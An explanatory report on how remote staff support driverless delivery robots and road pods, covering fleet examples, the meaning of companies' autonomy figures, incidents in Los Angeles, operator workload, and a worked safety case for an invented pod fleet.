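Most rules on remote staff were written with taxis, shuttles and lorries in mind. A delivery pod is a driverless vehicle that carries goods and has no seats. A crash cannot hurt anyone inside, but there is also no passenger to tell the control room about a problem such as a wheel caught in a drain.

### No passenger to protect, and none to help

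A vehicle without passengers can brake as hard as its tyres allow and wait ten minutes for an operator's answer without making a passenger late. Its operators also do not have to talk to frightened passengers, as Baidu's staff had to in Wuhan.

A delivery pod has no passenger who can press a button and say where it is stuck, so its operator relies on its sensors. If the sensors miss a problem, the operator may first hear of it from a customer whose groceries have not arrived, or from a passer-by. Somebody usually has to go to the pod to free it.

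Pavement robots are also far lighter and slower than cars. A Starship robot weighs about 23 kg empty and up to 33 kg loaded, according to DustBot's *How Starship Technologies Built the World’s Largest Delivery Robot Fleet*, and travels at a brisk walking pace. Dilly, a robot from Woowa Brothers, which runs the Korean delivery app Baemin, weighs just under 100 kg and can reach 15 km/h (Ko, 2026, *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot*). The R2, a road-going pod from the Californian company Nuro, belonged to the US class of low-speed vehicles, which have a top speed of 25 mph (40 km/h) and a loaded weight below 3,000 pounds (1,361 kg).

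A vehicle's kinetic energy, half its mass times the square of its speed, is a rough guide to how much harm it can do in a collision. The table uses the upper limits of the low-speed class for the R2 and assumed weights and speeds for the car and the lorry.

| Vehicle | Weight | Speed | Energy of motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starship robot, loaded | 33 kg | 6 km/h | 0.05 kJ |
| Dilly | 100 kg | 15 km/h | 0.9 kJ |
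| Nuro R2 | 1,361 kg | 40 km/h | 85 kJ |
| Car | 2,000 kg | 50 km/h | 190 kJ |
| Lorry | 20,000 kg | 80 km/h | 4,900 kJ |

The car has about 4,000 times the energy of the Starship robot. Slow robots are also easier to drive remotely. At 6 km/h, a delay of 0.3 seconds adds half a metre to the stopping distance. A robot that brakes when its connection fails also has no car close behind it.

A robot's kinetic energy depends more on its speed than its weight, which makes one Korean rule look odd. Outdoor robots that weigh more than 100 kg may not exceed 10 km/h. Woowa cut the weight of its Dilly robot by 8 per cent, which took it below the threshold and allowed it to travel at 15 km/h. At that speed, it has about twice the kinetic energy that the heavier version had at 10 km/h.

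Even light robots can be involved in serious injuries. In Los Angeles, injuries linked to Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics robots include a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone, according to the OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026). When a cyclist and a pavement robot collide, the cyclist is often moving faster, so slowing the robot gives limited protection.

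### Einride and Nuro: pods on the road

Einride, a Swedish company, builds electric lorries without a driver's cab. In about 2020, VentureBeat described Einride's plans for remote operators. An operator would watch a lorry drive itself and could take control by tapping a button, for example to steer it into a parking bay. If another lorry needed help, a message would flash on the screen and the operator would switch to that lorry. Einride required applicants for the job to hold a heavy vehicle licence.

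*Einride Unveils Remote Pod Operator Concept* (Payne, 2022) reports that by March 2022 Einride's remote pod operators no longer drove the pods, but observed and supported them in automated mode. Each operator supported "multiple pods at a time", but Payne does not say how many.

Giving up remote driving removes the danger of steering a heavy lorry over a mobile network. But it also means operators can't park the pod remotely. Parking is one of the best uses for remote driving, because it is done at low speed and Neumeier's participants parked about equally well at every delay. Without it, either the pod's software has to park at the loading bay or somebody at the depot has to help.

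The word "observe" does not make clear whether Einride's operators are Supervisors or Deciders in Koopman's terms. The number of moving lorries one person can reasonably support depends on which job they do. Einride said that its operators made for a stronger safety case, but how much they add also depends on their job.

Nuro's pods were closer to small cars, with cargo compartments in place of seats. In 2020, NHTSA exempted Nuro's R2 pod from several rules written for vehicles with a driver, including those on mirrors and windscreens. Nuro postponed mass production of its next pod in 2023, and in 2024 it turned to licensing its driving software to carmakers and ride-hailing companies.

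What Nuro told Senator Markey in 2026 about its remote staff therefore probably describes that business and not a delivery fleet.

One reason for the change may be that a pod on the road needs most of the software and remote support that a robotaxi does, but delivering groceries usually earns less than a taxi ride.

### Starship: 3,000 robots on the pavement

Starship, founded in Estonia in 2014, had more than 3,000 robots in eight countries in April 2026 and had completed 10 million deliveries, according to Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026). The robots had driven 22 million km and crossed roads about 200 million times, an average of 2.2 km and about 20 crossings per delivery.

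Starship says its robots now make more than 125,000 crossings a day "without active human supervision". If an employee had to watch each crossing for 20 seconds, the fleet would need almost 700 hours of staff time a day for crossings alone.

The company's phrase rules out constant human monitoring of every robot, but allows for staff who respond when a robot sends a request for help. DustBot describes the system as autonomous, with remote human oversight for unusual cases. Starship's announcement does not give the number of robots per operator.

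Operator time directly affects whether the business is profitable. Starship says a robot delivery costs $3 to $4 less than a courier delivery. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, nine to twelve extra minutes of operator time per delivery would cancel that saving. The long-term target is a total cost of about $1 per delivery, all of which would be used up by three minutes of operator time.

In June 2026, Starship Technologies (2026) announced that it would wind down its service on American university campuses and move more than 1,200 robots to grocery delivery in Europe and the United States. It is also expanding with Uber Eats and plans American launches in 2027, according to Estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership*. Ahti Heinla, Starship's chief executive, called campuses "closed, controlled environments" and said they had been the right place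 to begin. City streets are likely to have harder crossings and more unfamiliar obstacles, so a low rate of requests for help on campuses would be a poor guide to how many operators the company will need.

Coco relies more openly on people taking over. According to Sacra's *One Operator Manages Many Robots*, its operators supervise several robots through an interface like a video game's, and control passes to them in less than 300 ms. That is only the time needed to connect the controls, and the operator still has to work out why the robot stopped, which will usually take several seconds.

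### One delivery, from loading to handover

The following trip combines details from several fleets. It begins at a hub near the delivery area, where employees clean and maintain the robot and run diagnostic tests, according to an operator's account reproduced in *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark for the economics of delivery robots. The robot then drives to a shop, waits outside and alerts the staff.

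A delivery robot cannot fetch an order from the counter. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours following delivery robots in two districts of Seoul and interviewing the people around them. A café owner told them that human riders come in and collect the food, but "with robots, I have to take it outside and load it myself". If an order is too large for one robot, the staff split it and use the app's "SOS" function to call another.

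The pavement robots that Cheon and Shin followed had trouble with ramps, drainage grates, slight slopes and the raised paving that guides blind people. One shopkeeper had seen a robot wait behind a parked bicycle until somebody moved the bicycle. VentureBeat reported that software from Phantom Auto, which supplied several robot companies, let remote operators draw a path for the robot or steer it directly. An operator may be able to guide a robot round a bicycle, but if the bicycle blocks the whole pavement, somebody there has to move it.

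Companies differ most in how they supervise road crossings. Serve had a person supervise each one, at least in 2024, whereas Starship says its robots cross without active supervision. Some robots in Seoul could not cross because they were too slow for the green phase. An operator cannot extend the green phase but can tell such a robot to wait or take another route.

If the robot gets a wheel stuck, an operator may be able to drive it free. If it tips over, somebody has to lift it, often a passer-by. Rojas (2026) reports in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* that researchers who studied online videos found seven pedestrians pushing a stuck robot, one of whom then walked along with their arms around it. A company should not rely on untrained strangers to lift a 100 kg machine beside a road.

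When a Dilly comes within 100 metres of its destination, the customer gets a text message, then opens the compartment through a web page, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"B Mart Orders Delivered by Robots"... Baemin Launches Unmanned Robot Delivery Service*. Kim Byung-oh, the head of Woowa's robotics lab, told 전 (2026), in *"2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다"*, that almost 60 per cent of customers collect their goods within a minute. If a customer does not come down or cannot open the lid, a person may have to step in again.

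Cheon and Shin found that this person was sometimes hiding nearby. In the two districts they studied, employees in casual clothes and face masks followed the robots with smartphones and controllers, and stayed out of sight in nearby buildings unless a customer had trouble. The employees also drove the robots manually to their starting positions each morning. Cheon and Shin do not name the company, and Woowa says its service runs without staff accompanying the robots. A company that counted only remote interventions could report very few even if an employee followed every robot.

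### Where the 99.2 per cent comes from

Rojas's article of December 2026 reports that a delivery robot in Seoul completes 99.2 per cent of its route alone, and its headline adds that remote staff "still steer it through every crosswalk, jam and stuck wheel". Rojas took the figure from *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026), and Lee took it from a statement Woowa released on 2 December. The figure is Woowa's own count, not the result of a study.

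The headlines also changed the figure's meaning. Lee's headline refers to 99.2 per cent of journeys, but the text below it refers to the distance travelled. A similar mix-up happened in August, when Ko reported that 99 per cent of Dilly's "services" had needed no intervention, while Kim told 전 that the robots did about 99 per cent of the driving themselves. Robots could cover 99 per cent of the distance alone and still need an operator's help on every journey.

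Woowa's robots drive more than 7,000 km a month on their own, so the remaining 0.8 per cent comes to about 56 km. On a 2 km trip, 0.8 per cent is 16 metres, roughly the width of a large road. The company could therefore truthfully report 99.2 per cent autonomy even if an operator steered the robot across the most dangerous road on every trip.

The claim about "every crosswalk" is nevertheless doubtful. It does not appear in Lee's account of the company's statement, and it does not fit the distances. If a typical crossing is 8 metres wide, steering for 0.8 per cent of the distance covers only one crossing per kilometre, whereas Starship's robots average nine crossings per kilometre. Unless the robots in Seoul cross roads far less often, they must make most of their crossings without anybody steering.

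A share of distance also leaves out help that involves no driving. A robot adds no distance while it waits 20 minutes behind a parked bicycle, or while a worker picks it up after a fall. If an operator tells a robot that the road is clear and the robot then crosses by itself, the whole crossing may count as autonomous.

Other companies use other measures. Sacra reports that Starship's fleet runs autonomously more than 99 per cent of the time, and that Serve aims to involve remote operators in less than 5 per cent of its miles. Nobody can rank the three fleets from these figures. Time is probably a better measure than miles of how often robots get stuck, provided the company counts the time they spend waiting for help.

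Woowa also states, more usefully, that remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level. This measure counts each intervention once, whether the operator guides the robot over a short crossing or along a long stretch of pavement. The company did not give the rates themselves, so the fall could have been from eight interventions per delivery to one, or from 0.8 to 0.1.

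### One operator and twenty robots

When the service began in February 2025, one operator had to watch two or three robots continuously. By April 2026 each operator was handling more than ten, and the figure is now more than 20, according to *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026). Woowa attributes the increase to a new monitoring system that gives operators a task only when a robot needs help. In Koopman's terms, the operators have changed from Supervisors to Deciders and Responders.

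The fleet has only about 20 robots, so one operator is now enough to look after all of them. The ratio doesn't show the maximum number of robots that operator could handle.

Research on how operators divide their attention lags behind practice. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) tracked people's eyes as they watched two robots on six video feeds, then asked them why they had looked from one robot to the other. They aim to adapt the robots' behaviour so that a harmless movement does not draw an operator's attention away from a risky one. They left larger fleets for later work.

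The load formula for control rooms, which compares incoming work with the staff on duty, gives a rough idea of what one operator can manage. If each of the 20 robots needed help once an hour for a minute and a half, the operator would get a request every three minutes on average and be busy half the time, a load of 0.5. The number of robots comes from Woowa, but the frequency and length of the requests are assumptions.

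At this load, a robot that asks for help will find the only operator busy about half the time. In a pool of 70 agents with the same load, somebody would almost always be free. A long job also disrupts the small fleet more. If a robot tips over and the operator spends 15 minutes directing a field worker to it, the other 19 cannot get help until the operator finishes.

In heavy rain, each robot might need help every 20 minutes. The load would then be 1.5, more than one person can handle. Eventually, about seven of the 20 robots would be standing still at any time, each waiting around eight minutes for the operator. Bad weather is a realistic test because Kim said the company was still improving the software to drive reliably in it and wants robots to take orders when conditions are difficult for human riders.

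The 99.2 per cent figure would greatly overstate how many robots one operator can support, because it leaves out the time needed to understand each scene, answer questions, talk to customers and send out help. Driving the remaining 56 km at 3 km/h would take about 19 hours a month. The service runs 14 hours a day, or about 420 hours a month, so driving would take up less than 5 per cent of one person's time. On that basis, one operator could support more than 400 robots.

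### Two incidents in Los Angeles

In September 2022, police closed off the area around Hollywood High School after a report of a shooting, which turned out to be a hoax. A Serve robot stopped at the police tape, somebody lifted the tape, and the robot drove through the scene. Serve told TechCrunch, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that a remote operator, not the software, had decided to cross.

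A Serve spokesperson told Gizmodo that the cause was "human error in navigating a blockage". The company's procedure was to find another route and never cross barrier tape, according to Vice. The operator may have taken the lifted tape as permission. It can be hard to tell from a narrow video picture whether the person holding the tape is a police officer or a bystander.

Nobody got hurt, and the operator's mistake had nothing to do with steering skill. Amit Rosenzweig, head of the remote driving company Ottopia, told VentureBeat that people need three or four days to become fully comfortable operating delivery robots. That may be enough to learn the controls, but operators also have to learn whose instructions to follow and when to keep a robot stopped even though the way ahead is open.

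In the second incident, on 27 December 2024, a Waymo robotaxi hit a Serve robot in West Hollywood. The robot had crossed a street and reached the kerb, and was backing up slightly to line up with the ramp when the robotaxi turned right and hit it, according to TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024). The robotaxi braked hard and was travelling at 4 mph (6 km/h) on impact. Neither machine was damaged. TechCrunch reported that a person was supervising the robot remotely, as was standard for Serve's crossings.

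In its report to NHTSA on what appears to be the same collision, Waymo states that the robotaxi had a green light and the robot faced a steady red hand, the signal not to cross. The supervisor may have let the robot start on red, or the robot may have started in time but still been in the road when the signal changed, like the robots in Seoul that were too slow for the lights.

Either way, stopping would not have made the robot safe. A supervisor who is unsure can stop a robot on a pavement, but a robot in the middle of a crossing has to reach the other side, and a kerb it cannot climb leaves it in the path of turning cars. Before the robot set off, the supervisor needed to check that it had enough time to cross and a clear ramp at the far end.

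### Wheelchair users and the kerb ramp

Ramps are also where robots cause some of the worst problems for disabled pedestrians. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) cites research by Bennett and colleagues on people with motor disabilities, which describes a robot blocking a kerb ramp and preventing a wheelchair user from getting from the street back onto the pavement.

Robots and wheelchairs both need the ramp, so a robot waiting to cross will tend to stop where a wheelchair user has to pass. If the robot has stopped as a precaution to wait for an operator, someone on foot can step up onto the kerb beside it, but a wheelchair user may have to stay in the road with the traffic until the operator answers.

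A remote operator could solve the problem by backing the robot up a metre, as long as the operator can see what is behind it. Kim told 전 that Dilly's older model had a blind spot directly behind it. The new model has a rear camera. A better solution would be software that keeps robots from waiting on ramps at all, because it would not depend on anyone answering in time.

The robots in Seoul also signal people to make way. Cheon and Shin saw them honk or announce "Hello, I'm delivering, let me pass" to people in their path, but drive silently round dogs, signs and boxes. Pedestrians usually stepped aside. The announcement doesn't help people who cannot hear it, and people who move slowly or have no room to turn may be unable to step aside.

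In a widely viewed video from Los Angeles, a Serve robot repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter. Rojas reports that Serve said nobody was controlling the robot remotely. According to the company, a safety system meant to predict where pedestrians would go and give way to them had instead made the robot get in the man's way.

A robot in that situation may never send a request for help, because its software is working as designed. Operators who wait for requests, as Woowa's now do, would not have known about the man. A fleet run this way needs a way for people on the pavement to call the operator, such as a large button on the robot that stops it and opens a voice connection. The button would have to be within reach of somebody sitting down.

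## How to show that a remotely supported pod fleet is safe

A company that wants to run driverless delivery pods on public roads has to convince a regulator, an insurer or a city that the pods are safe enough. It usually does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The argument breaks a broad claim, such as "these pods are safe enough on these routes", into narrower claims that a test or measurement can settle. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can then look for the claim that fails.

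*Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues, 2021) examines how to move the safety driver's job from a trial vehicle to a remote site. TRL, a British transport research company, did the study as part of Project Endeavour. Britain's code of practice requires trial organisers to prepare a safety case showing that they have reduced the risk to a tolerable level. For trials with a safety driver on board, safety cases have concentrated on how staff run the trial. When the operator is remote, the safety case must also cover the equipment they depend on, such as the cameras and the data link.

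*Automated road transport systems* (2024), a guide from the French government's transport directorate (DGITM), states that if a system relies on remote intervention to operate safely, the safety demonstration has to include that intervention. A company that presents its operators as a safeguard therefore has to account for their mistakes too.

### The fleet and the help it needs

As an example, an invented fleet of 20 pods delivers groceries in a town for 12 hours a day. The pods drive at up to 30 km/h on ordinary streets, along routes the company has mapped. Two remote operators are on duty, and a technician with a van can reach any pod. The international standard ISO 7856, *Intelligent transport systems* (2025), covers vehicles of this kind, which are driverless, follow set routes, carry passengers or goods, and go no faster than 32 km/h.

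The company must first decide whether its operators should advise the pods or drive them. Hans and Walter propose to decide this by dividing the operating conditions (the ODD) into six layers and asking, for each, what the software cannot do and which kind of help would make up for it. They applied the method only to a motorway lorry and left last-mile delivery to later research. The right-hand column of the table applies the same questions to the invented pods.

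| Layer | Motorway lorry | Delivery pod |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Remote driving can cover miles without lane markings | The company leaves such roads off its routes |
| Signs and signals | Both can help, but assistance requires a stop first | The pod stops at the line and sends a request |
| Temporary changes, such as roadworks | Remote driving, because a stop disrupts traffic | Assistance or a detour |
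| Moving road users | Usually neither, for lack of time | Neither |
| Weather and light | Driving in poor visibility, assistance for rerouting | Assistance, plus a short drive to the kerb in sudden fog |
| Network | Assistance, which tolerates a weaker signal | Assistance |

The pods rarely need a remote driver who can take over while they are moving and steer them for miles. A pod that stops on a town street also holds up less traffic than a lorry that stops on a motorway, so remote assistance should be the normal mode.

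Sometimes advice will not be enough, for example if the software accepts no path round an obstacle. ISO recommends trying assistance first, then allows remote driving at up to 6 km/h for up to 60 seconds, starting and ending at a standstill. At most, this moves the pod 100 metres, which can get it out of a junction but not back to its depot, so the technician has to take it the rest of the way.

Kalaiyarasan and colleagues rate remote assistance for last-mile delivery green, the lowest of their three risk levels, but they have in mind delivery on pavements, cycle lanes and other places with few other vehicles. They rate assistance on public roads amber, and remote driving through complex places on those roads red. The ratings describe the risk before any safeguards, and a very small team devised them without extensive testing. The invented fleet should assume an amber rating.

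### Ten claims

The first six rows of the table cover what a pod and its operator do together. The other four cover conditions that all six depend on.

| Claim | Hazard | Safeguard | Test | Figure to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pod stops safely without a link | It stands in a junction, or another vehicle hits it | Software on board takes it to a mapped stopping place | Cut the link all along each route, then for all 20 pods at once | Minutes spent standing in traffic lanes after a lost link |
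| It sends a request when it should | It misreads a scene and drives on | Separate detectors for cones, tape and hand signals force a stop | Stage scenes that should trigger a request | Missed requests per 1,000 km of reviewed video |
| It gets a correct answer | An operator clears a real hazard | One question per prompt, and a check on board | Give operators hidden test requests and pods wrong answers | Operator errors and pod rejections, by type of question |
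| It gets the answer in time at the worst credible load | Pods block a street or a fire engine | A reserve operator, and fewer pods on the road as waits grow | Simulate a storm with one operator busy | Longest waits, by where the pod stands |
| It rejects stale or dangerous commands | It acts on a scene that has changed | Answers expire, and the pod checks again before moving | Delay, repeat and reorder commands | Expired commands that a pod obeyed |
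| Operators drive it only within set limits | It hits something the cameras missed | Fixed limits on speed, time and place | Try to break each limit | Collisions per 100 remote manoeuvres |
| Each command goes to the right pod | The wrong pod moves | Each answer carries the number of its request | Put two pods in lookalike places | Wrong-pod commands, including corrected ones |
| Operators stay alert | A tired operator clicks "proceed" | Short spells at the desk | Place hidden tests late in the shift | Errors by hour of shift |
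| A new shift knows about open problems | An operator moves a pod without knowing why it stopped | A shared list, which the new operator reads back | Plant a problem just before the change | Errors in the first 15 minutes |
| Nobody else can send commands | An intruder moves or stops the pods | Signed commands and limits that no message can change | Let specialists attack the system | Minutes needed to cut off a stolen login |

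### When the link fails

A pod that loses its link still has its sensors and driving software. It can therefore continue to the next mapped stopping place and wait there, whereas a remotely driven car has to brake on the spot.

The company has to find the places on its routes where a pod that loses its link cannot stop safely. Cutting the link every 50 metres along 30 km of road gives 600 trials. Engineers can run most of them in simulation and repeat the worst ones on the street. If a pod stops in a junction or across a fire station's exit, the company takes that street off the route. The test with all 20 pods matters because five pods may try to stop in a lay-by that has room for only one.

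Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems*, suggest that the company running a fleet should define its own "Fleet Operational Design Domain", narrower than the developer's, to keep vehicles where communication is reliable. This is sensible because good coverage means fewer stops. But the pod must also stop safely when coverage fails, so a map of signal strength cannot replace the trials.

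### Requests that a pod never sends

The request log doesn't include requests that a pod should have sent but didn't. To find these, somebody has to review video of ordinary driving for moments when the pod should have stopped.

If the pods average 10 km/h including stops, the fleet covers 72,000 km a month. Reviewing 1 per cent of this at normal speed takes 72 hours. Suppose the reviewers find no missed requests in those 720 km. A statistical rule of thumb is that if no events occur in *n* trials, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. The true rate here is therefore probably below 3 missed requests per 720 km, so the fleet could still be missing almost 300 a month.

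A random sample is therefore too weak on its own. Reviewers should also look where trouble is likely, such as on streets with roadworks permits and in trips with hard braking or complaints. Comparing pods would help too. If one pod sends a request about a row of cones and another drives past the same cones 15 minutes later without sending one, reviewers should find out why.

The model fleet of 100 to 300 robotaxis that Ma and colleagues analysed relies on people much more at this point. Its remote operators monitor the vehicles continuously and have to notice when one needs to stop. An operator's failure to notice reaches the highest of the study's five risk levels. In the invented fleet, each operator has ten pods and spends much of the day answering requests, so the company should not count on operators to notice a pod in trouble, although they may.

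### How many wrong answers get through

All the inputs in this illustrative calculation are invented. The fleet sends 10,000 requests a month, and 5 per cent of them involve a real hazard, such as a person partly hidden behind an obstacle. Operators answer wrongly in 1 per cent of those cases. The pod rejects 90 per cent of the wrong answers and acts on the other 10 per cent.

unsafe actions = requests × share with a hazard × operator error rate × share of wrong answers accepted

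10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.5 a month

An unsafe action is not necessarily a crash, since the pod may still brake in time or the person may step aside.

The weakest input is the assumption that the pod rejects 90 per cent of wrong answers. If the pod cannot judge the thing it asked about, as in the Austin school bus incident, it may reject none of them. There would then be 5 unsafe actions a month, or about one every six days, instead of one every two months.

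An average rejection rate can hide this problem. Suppose nine out of ten wrong answers propose a bad path, and the pod rejects them all. The tenth misstates a traffic signal, and the pod always accepts it. The average rejection rate is 90 per cent, but every unsafe action comes from a wrong answer about a signal, so the company has to measure the rate separately for each type of question.

ISO describes situations in which an on-board check would help little. In one, a vehicle stops at a junction without traffic lights, and its sensors do not reach far enough to the side. A remote assistant looks through additional cameras and advises when it is safe to pull out. If the assistant overlooks a car, the ADS has no good evidence for rejecting the advice. The standard leaves out left turns at junctions because of their complexity and the assistant's workload, but the right turns and crossings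 it includes have the same weakness. The invented fleet should avoid such junctions.

The company could require a second operator's opinion on questions it cannot avoid. This would reduce 5 unsafe actions to 0.05 if the two operators made mistakes independently, but they look at the same picture, so they may make the same mistakes. If the second operator repeated half of the first one's mistakes, 2.5 unsafe actions would remain. The second opinion would also occupy the fleet's only other operator.

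Remote operators give too few wrong answers in real service to show how well the pods reject them. At five a month, the company would collect only 60 in a year, spread over several types of question. Engineers should feed the pods several hundred wrong answers to each type of question, in simulation and on a closed track.

### Two operators on a bad day

Ten thousand requests a month come to about 28 per operating hour. If each takes 90 seconds, the two operators are busy about a third of the time, and a pod waits some ten seconds on average. When one of them goes to lunch, the average wait rises to about two minutes. (These figures come from a standard queueing model, in which requests arrive at random and the time each one takes varies widely.)

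The company has to define its worst credible load in advance, or it will be tempted to choose a mild one. Suppose two operators support 20 pods. A storm has put out the traffic lights, each pod drives for only ten minutes between requests, and one operator is on the phone about a crash. The other can answer 40 requests an hour. The queue settles when about 13 pods are standing still, and each request waits about 18 minutes.

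Taking all but five pods off the road cuts the average wait to about a minute, but one request in five still waits more than two minutes. If a third trained employee takes over the empty desk, that share falls to about one in a hundred. The company should therefore keep a trained employee on call who can start within minutes. The software should also begin parking pods automatically as waits grow, because the operators will be too busy to decide.

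According to Kalaiyarasan and colleagues, remote assistance should not be time-critical or safety-critical. A pod at the kerb can easily meet this condition, but one stopped in a traffic lane meets it only until an ambulance needs to get past. The maximum wait for assistance should depend on where the pod has stopped, perhaps ten minutes at the kerb and two in a lane.

### Old answers, wrong pods and intruders

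An operator's answer is based on the scene in the picture, and that scene may have changed by the time the pod receives the answer. ISO uses the term "distance error due to latency" for the difference between another road user's actual distance and the distance the operator sees. If the picture is half a second old, a car approaching at 50 km/h is 7 metres closer than it looks. If the operator then thinks for three seconds, the car travels another 42 metres.

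Each answer should therefore expire a set time after the camera took the picture. If the count started when the operator clicked, an answer based on a frozen picture would appear fresh. For this to work, the clocks in the vehicle and the control centre must agree, and the standard requires them to match within 0.05 seconds. An answer about a parked lorry might stay valid for a minute, but one about a gap in traffic is out of date almost at once, so the pods should judge gaps themselves.

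An operator with ten pods can also confuse them, especially if two are waiting at similar roadworks. The request number prevents the software from sending an answer to the wrong pod, but it does not help an operator who looks at the picture from one pod and the map for another. Showing only one request at a time removes most of this risk. Mix-ups are harder to prevent when requests come by telephone. If a police officer calls to have the pod outside the bank moved and there are two nearby, the operator should ask for the number painted on it and flash its lights before moving it.

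Hackers are a bigger problem for remotely supported vehicles than for ordinary ones. TRL's *ENCODE Work Package 7.3 Final Report* explains that the industry has largely dealt with hackers by limiting or eliminating safety-critical inputs from outside the vehicle, but remote operation needs such inputs. The best protection is a set of limits in the pod that no remote message can change. An intruder with a stolen login could then give bad advice or drive a pod 100 metres at walking pace, but could not send it down the street at 30 km/h. The stop command also needs care, because somebody who can stop all 20 pods at once can block a town. A pod could respond to a remote stop command by driving to the nearest safe stopping place, except when a person is in danger.

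A Swiss project checked 80 of its 193 requirements for remote operation with a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system (Scherwey, 2026, *Sicherer Betrieb fahrerloser automatisierter Fahrzeuge*). The other 113 requirements need different evidence. Passing a penetration test would be an important part of the invented fleet's safety case, but the fleet would need much more evidence on security.

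### Driving at walking pace

ISO requires equipment on the vehicle to check the connection continuously during remote driving and to stop the vehicle if the connection is not good enough. At 6 km/h, a pod that takes half a second to detect a lost connection can stop within about a metre. But a low speed limit does not prevent collisions, as Tesla's crashes showed.

An operator could get round the 60-second limit by starting one session after another. The pod should count these sessions and block a second one until another employee approves it. The company should also record every manoeuvre, including the successful ones, so that it can calculate a failure rate, which is missing for Tesla.

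### Choosing, training and testing operators

Kalaiyarasan and colleagues drew up requirements for remote operators from national trial guidelines, job descriptions and 17 interviews. Their requirements for remote assistants are a driving licence for the type of vehicle, an understanding of what the system can and cannot do, and training in stopping the vehicle in an emergency. People who control a vehicle remotely also need several years' driving experience and training in recognising hazardous situations and knowing when to intervene.

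This division does not suit the invented fleet. An assistant who decides whether a shape is a shadow or a person needs hazard training at least as much as someone who steers a pod at walking pace. The pods' operators do both jobs, so they should meet the fuller list. They also need regular driving practice, because an operator who makes one 100-metre manoeuvre a week drives only about 5 km a year.

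The most detailed British guidance on staff is BSI's *Human factors for remote operation of vehicles* (BSI Flex 1887). Researchers at Coventry University (2024) were technical authors for the first version, and the second followed in January 2025. The guidance covers how to select, train and assess operators, maintain their competence and design their workstations. But it is a guide, so the company still has to decide what an operator must achieve to pass, and defend that decision in the safety case.

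The error calculation gives one possible pass mark. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an operator errs in fewer than 1 per cent of hazardous requests, the company would need about 300 correct answers in a row, which would take two and a half hours at 30 seconds each. But an exam made up only of hazardous requests would be easier than the job, where 19 requests out of 20 are harmless and an operator may get used to clicking "proceed". An exam with the same mixture as the job would need 6,000 questions and take 50 hours.

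A better method is to hide tests among the real requests. The operator sees a recorded scene with a hazard in it, but no pod is waiting for the answer. One test per operator every three hours would produce 240 tests a month and raise the share of hazardous requests only from 5 to about 7 per cent. If operators err 1 per cent of the time, the company should see two or three mistakes a month. The software should hold tests back while a real pod is waiting.

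The same tests can measure fatigue. Ma and colleagues put shift length among their top priorities, and Kalaiyarasan and colleagues call for guidelines on working hours for each kind of remote operation, but neither recommends a limit. The company can begin with a cautious one, such as six hours a day at the desk with frequent breaks, and compare operators' errors early and late in the shift. Staffing two desks for 12 hours a day would then take at least four people, plus cover for breaks.

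Handovers between shifts are a separate danger. If an operator stops a pod because a child is playing behind it and then goes home, the next operator may see an empty street and a pod that seems ready to leave. The two desks should change shifts at different times so that one person always knows what has been happening, and nobody should hand over during a remote manoeuvre. Temporary permissions, such as permission to ignore a broken signal, should expire at handover unless the new operator renews them.

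### What the standards leave to the company

The international standard ISO 7856 already contains performance requirements and test procedures for slow vehicles on set routes. A draft, ISO's *Road Vehicles*, sets out principles for remote support, including handovers, based on human abilities and limits. It covers people who monitor or assist slow vehicles, but leaves out remote drivers, training, licensing and fitness for the job. A third project is to classify remote support functions and set performance requirements for them. DIN's *Intelligent transport systems* lists its start date as 20 January 2026. A common classification would make it easier to compare companies' figures.

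BSI has also published *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles* (2025) and *System aspects for remote operation of vehicles*, which covers cameras, communication, vehicle control and security.

Ma and colleagues offer the most systematic list of what can go wrong. They identified 43 main hazards and 912 ways they could arise, and derived 63 measures for remote operation, which they ranked for companies with limited budgets. A measure's safety score is the average risk of the hazards it addresses, multiplied by the share of hazards it affects. This favours general measures. A measure that prevented only one of 20 hazards would score 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, in the lowest band, even if that hazard had the highest risk level of 5.

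A company can use that ranking to decide what to do first, but should not use it to decide what goes into the safety case. The safeguard against intruders addresses only one hazard, but without it a pod could obey an intruder and hurt someone.

No document mentioned here settles how safe a remotely supported fleet must be. British guidance in 2021 required a remote operator to be at least as safe as a driver in the vehicle, but Kalaiyarasan and colleagues found no measure of safety in it. Without such a measure, nobody can say whether 0.5 unsafe actions a month is acceptable.

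### From safety monitor to remote support

Kalaiyarasan and colleagues recommend that early trials keep a safety driver on board, or a person nearby who can see the vehicle and stop it. A pod has no seat for a safety monitor, so the invented company has to start with ordinary cars that carry the pod's sensors and software. It then adds vehicles while the staff on the street move further away.

| Stage | Vehicles | Help on the street | Vehicles per operator |
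|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 cars with the pod's system | A safety monitor in each | 1 |
| 2 | 4 pods | An employee with a stop button follows each pod | 2 |
| 3 | 10 pods | A technician within 5 minutes | 5 |
| 4 | 20 pods | A technician within 15 minutes | 10 |

The first stage can provide the missing measure of safety. The company could send a random half of the requests to the safety monitor in the car and the other half to a remote operator. Reviewers would then compare the monitor's and the operator's errors without knowing who gave which answer. Telling a 1 per cent error rate from a 2 per cent one would take several thousand requests involving hazards, far more than two cars would make on the road, so the company would have to stage most of them on a test track.

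In the first two stages, the employee on the street should intervene only to prevent harm, and the company should count each intervention as a failure of remote support. Otherwise the trial would mainly show that the pods are safe when someone is there to step in.

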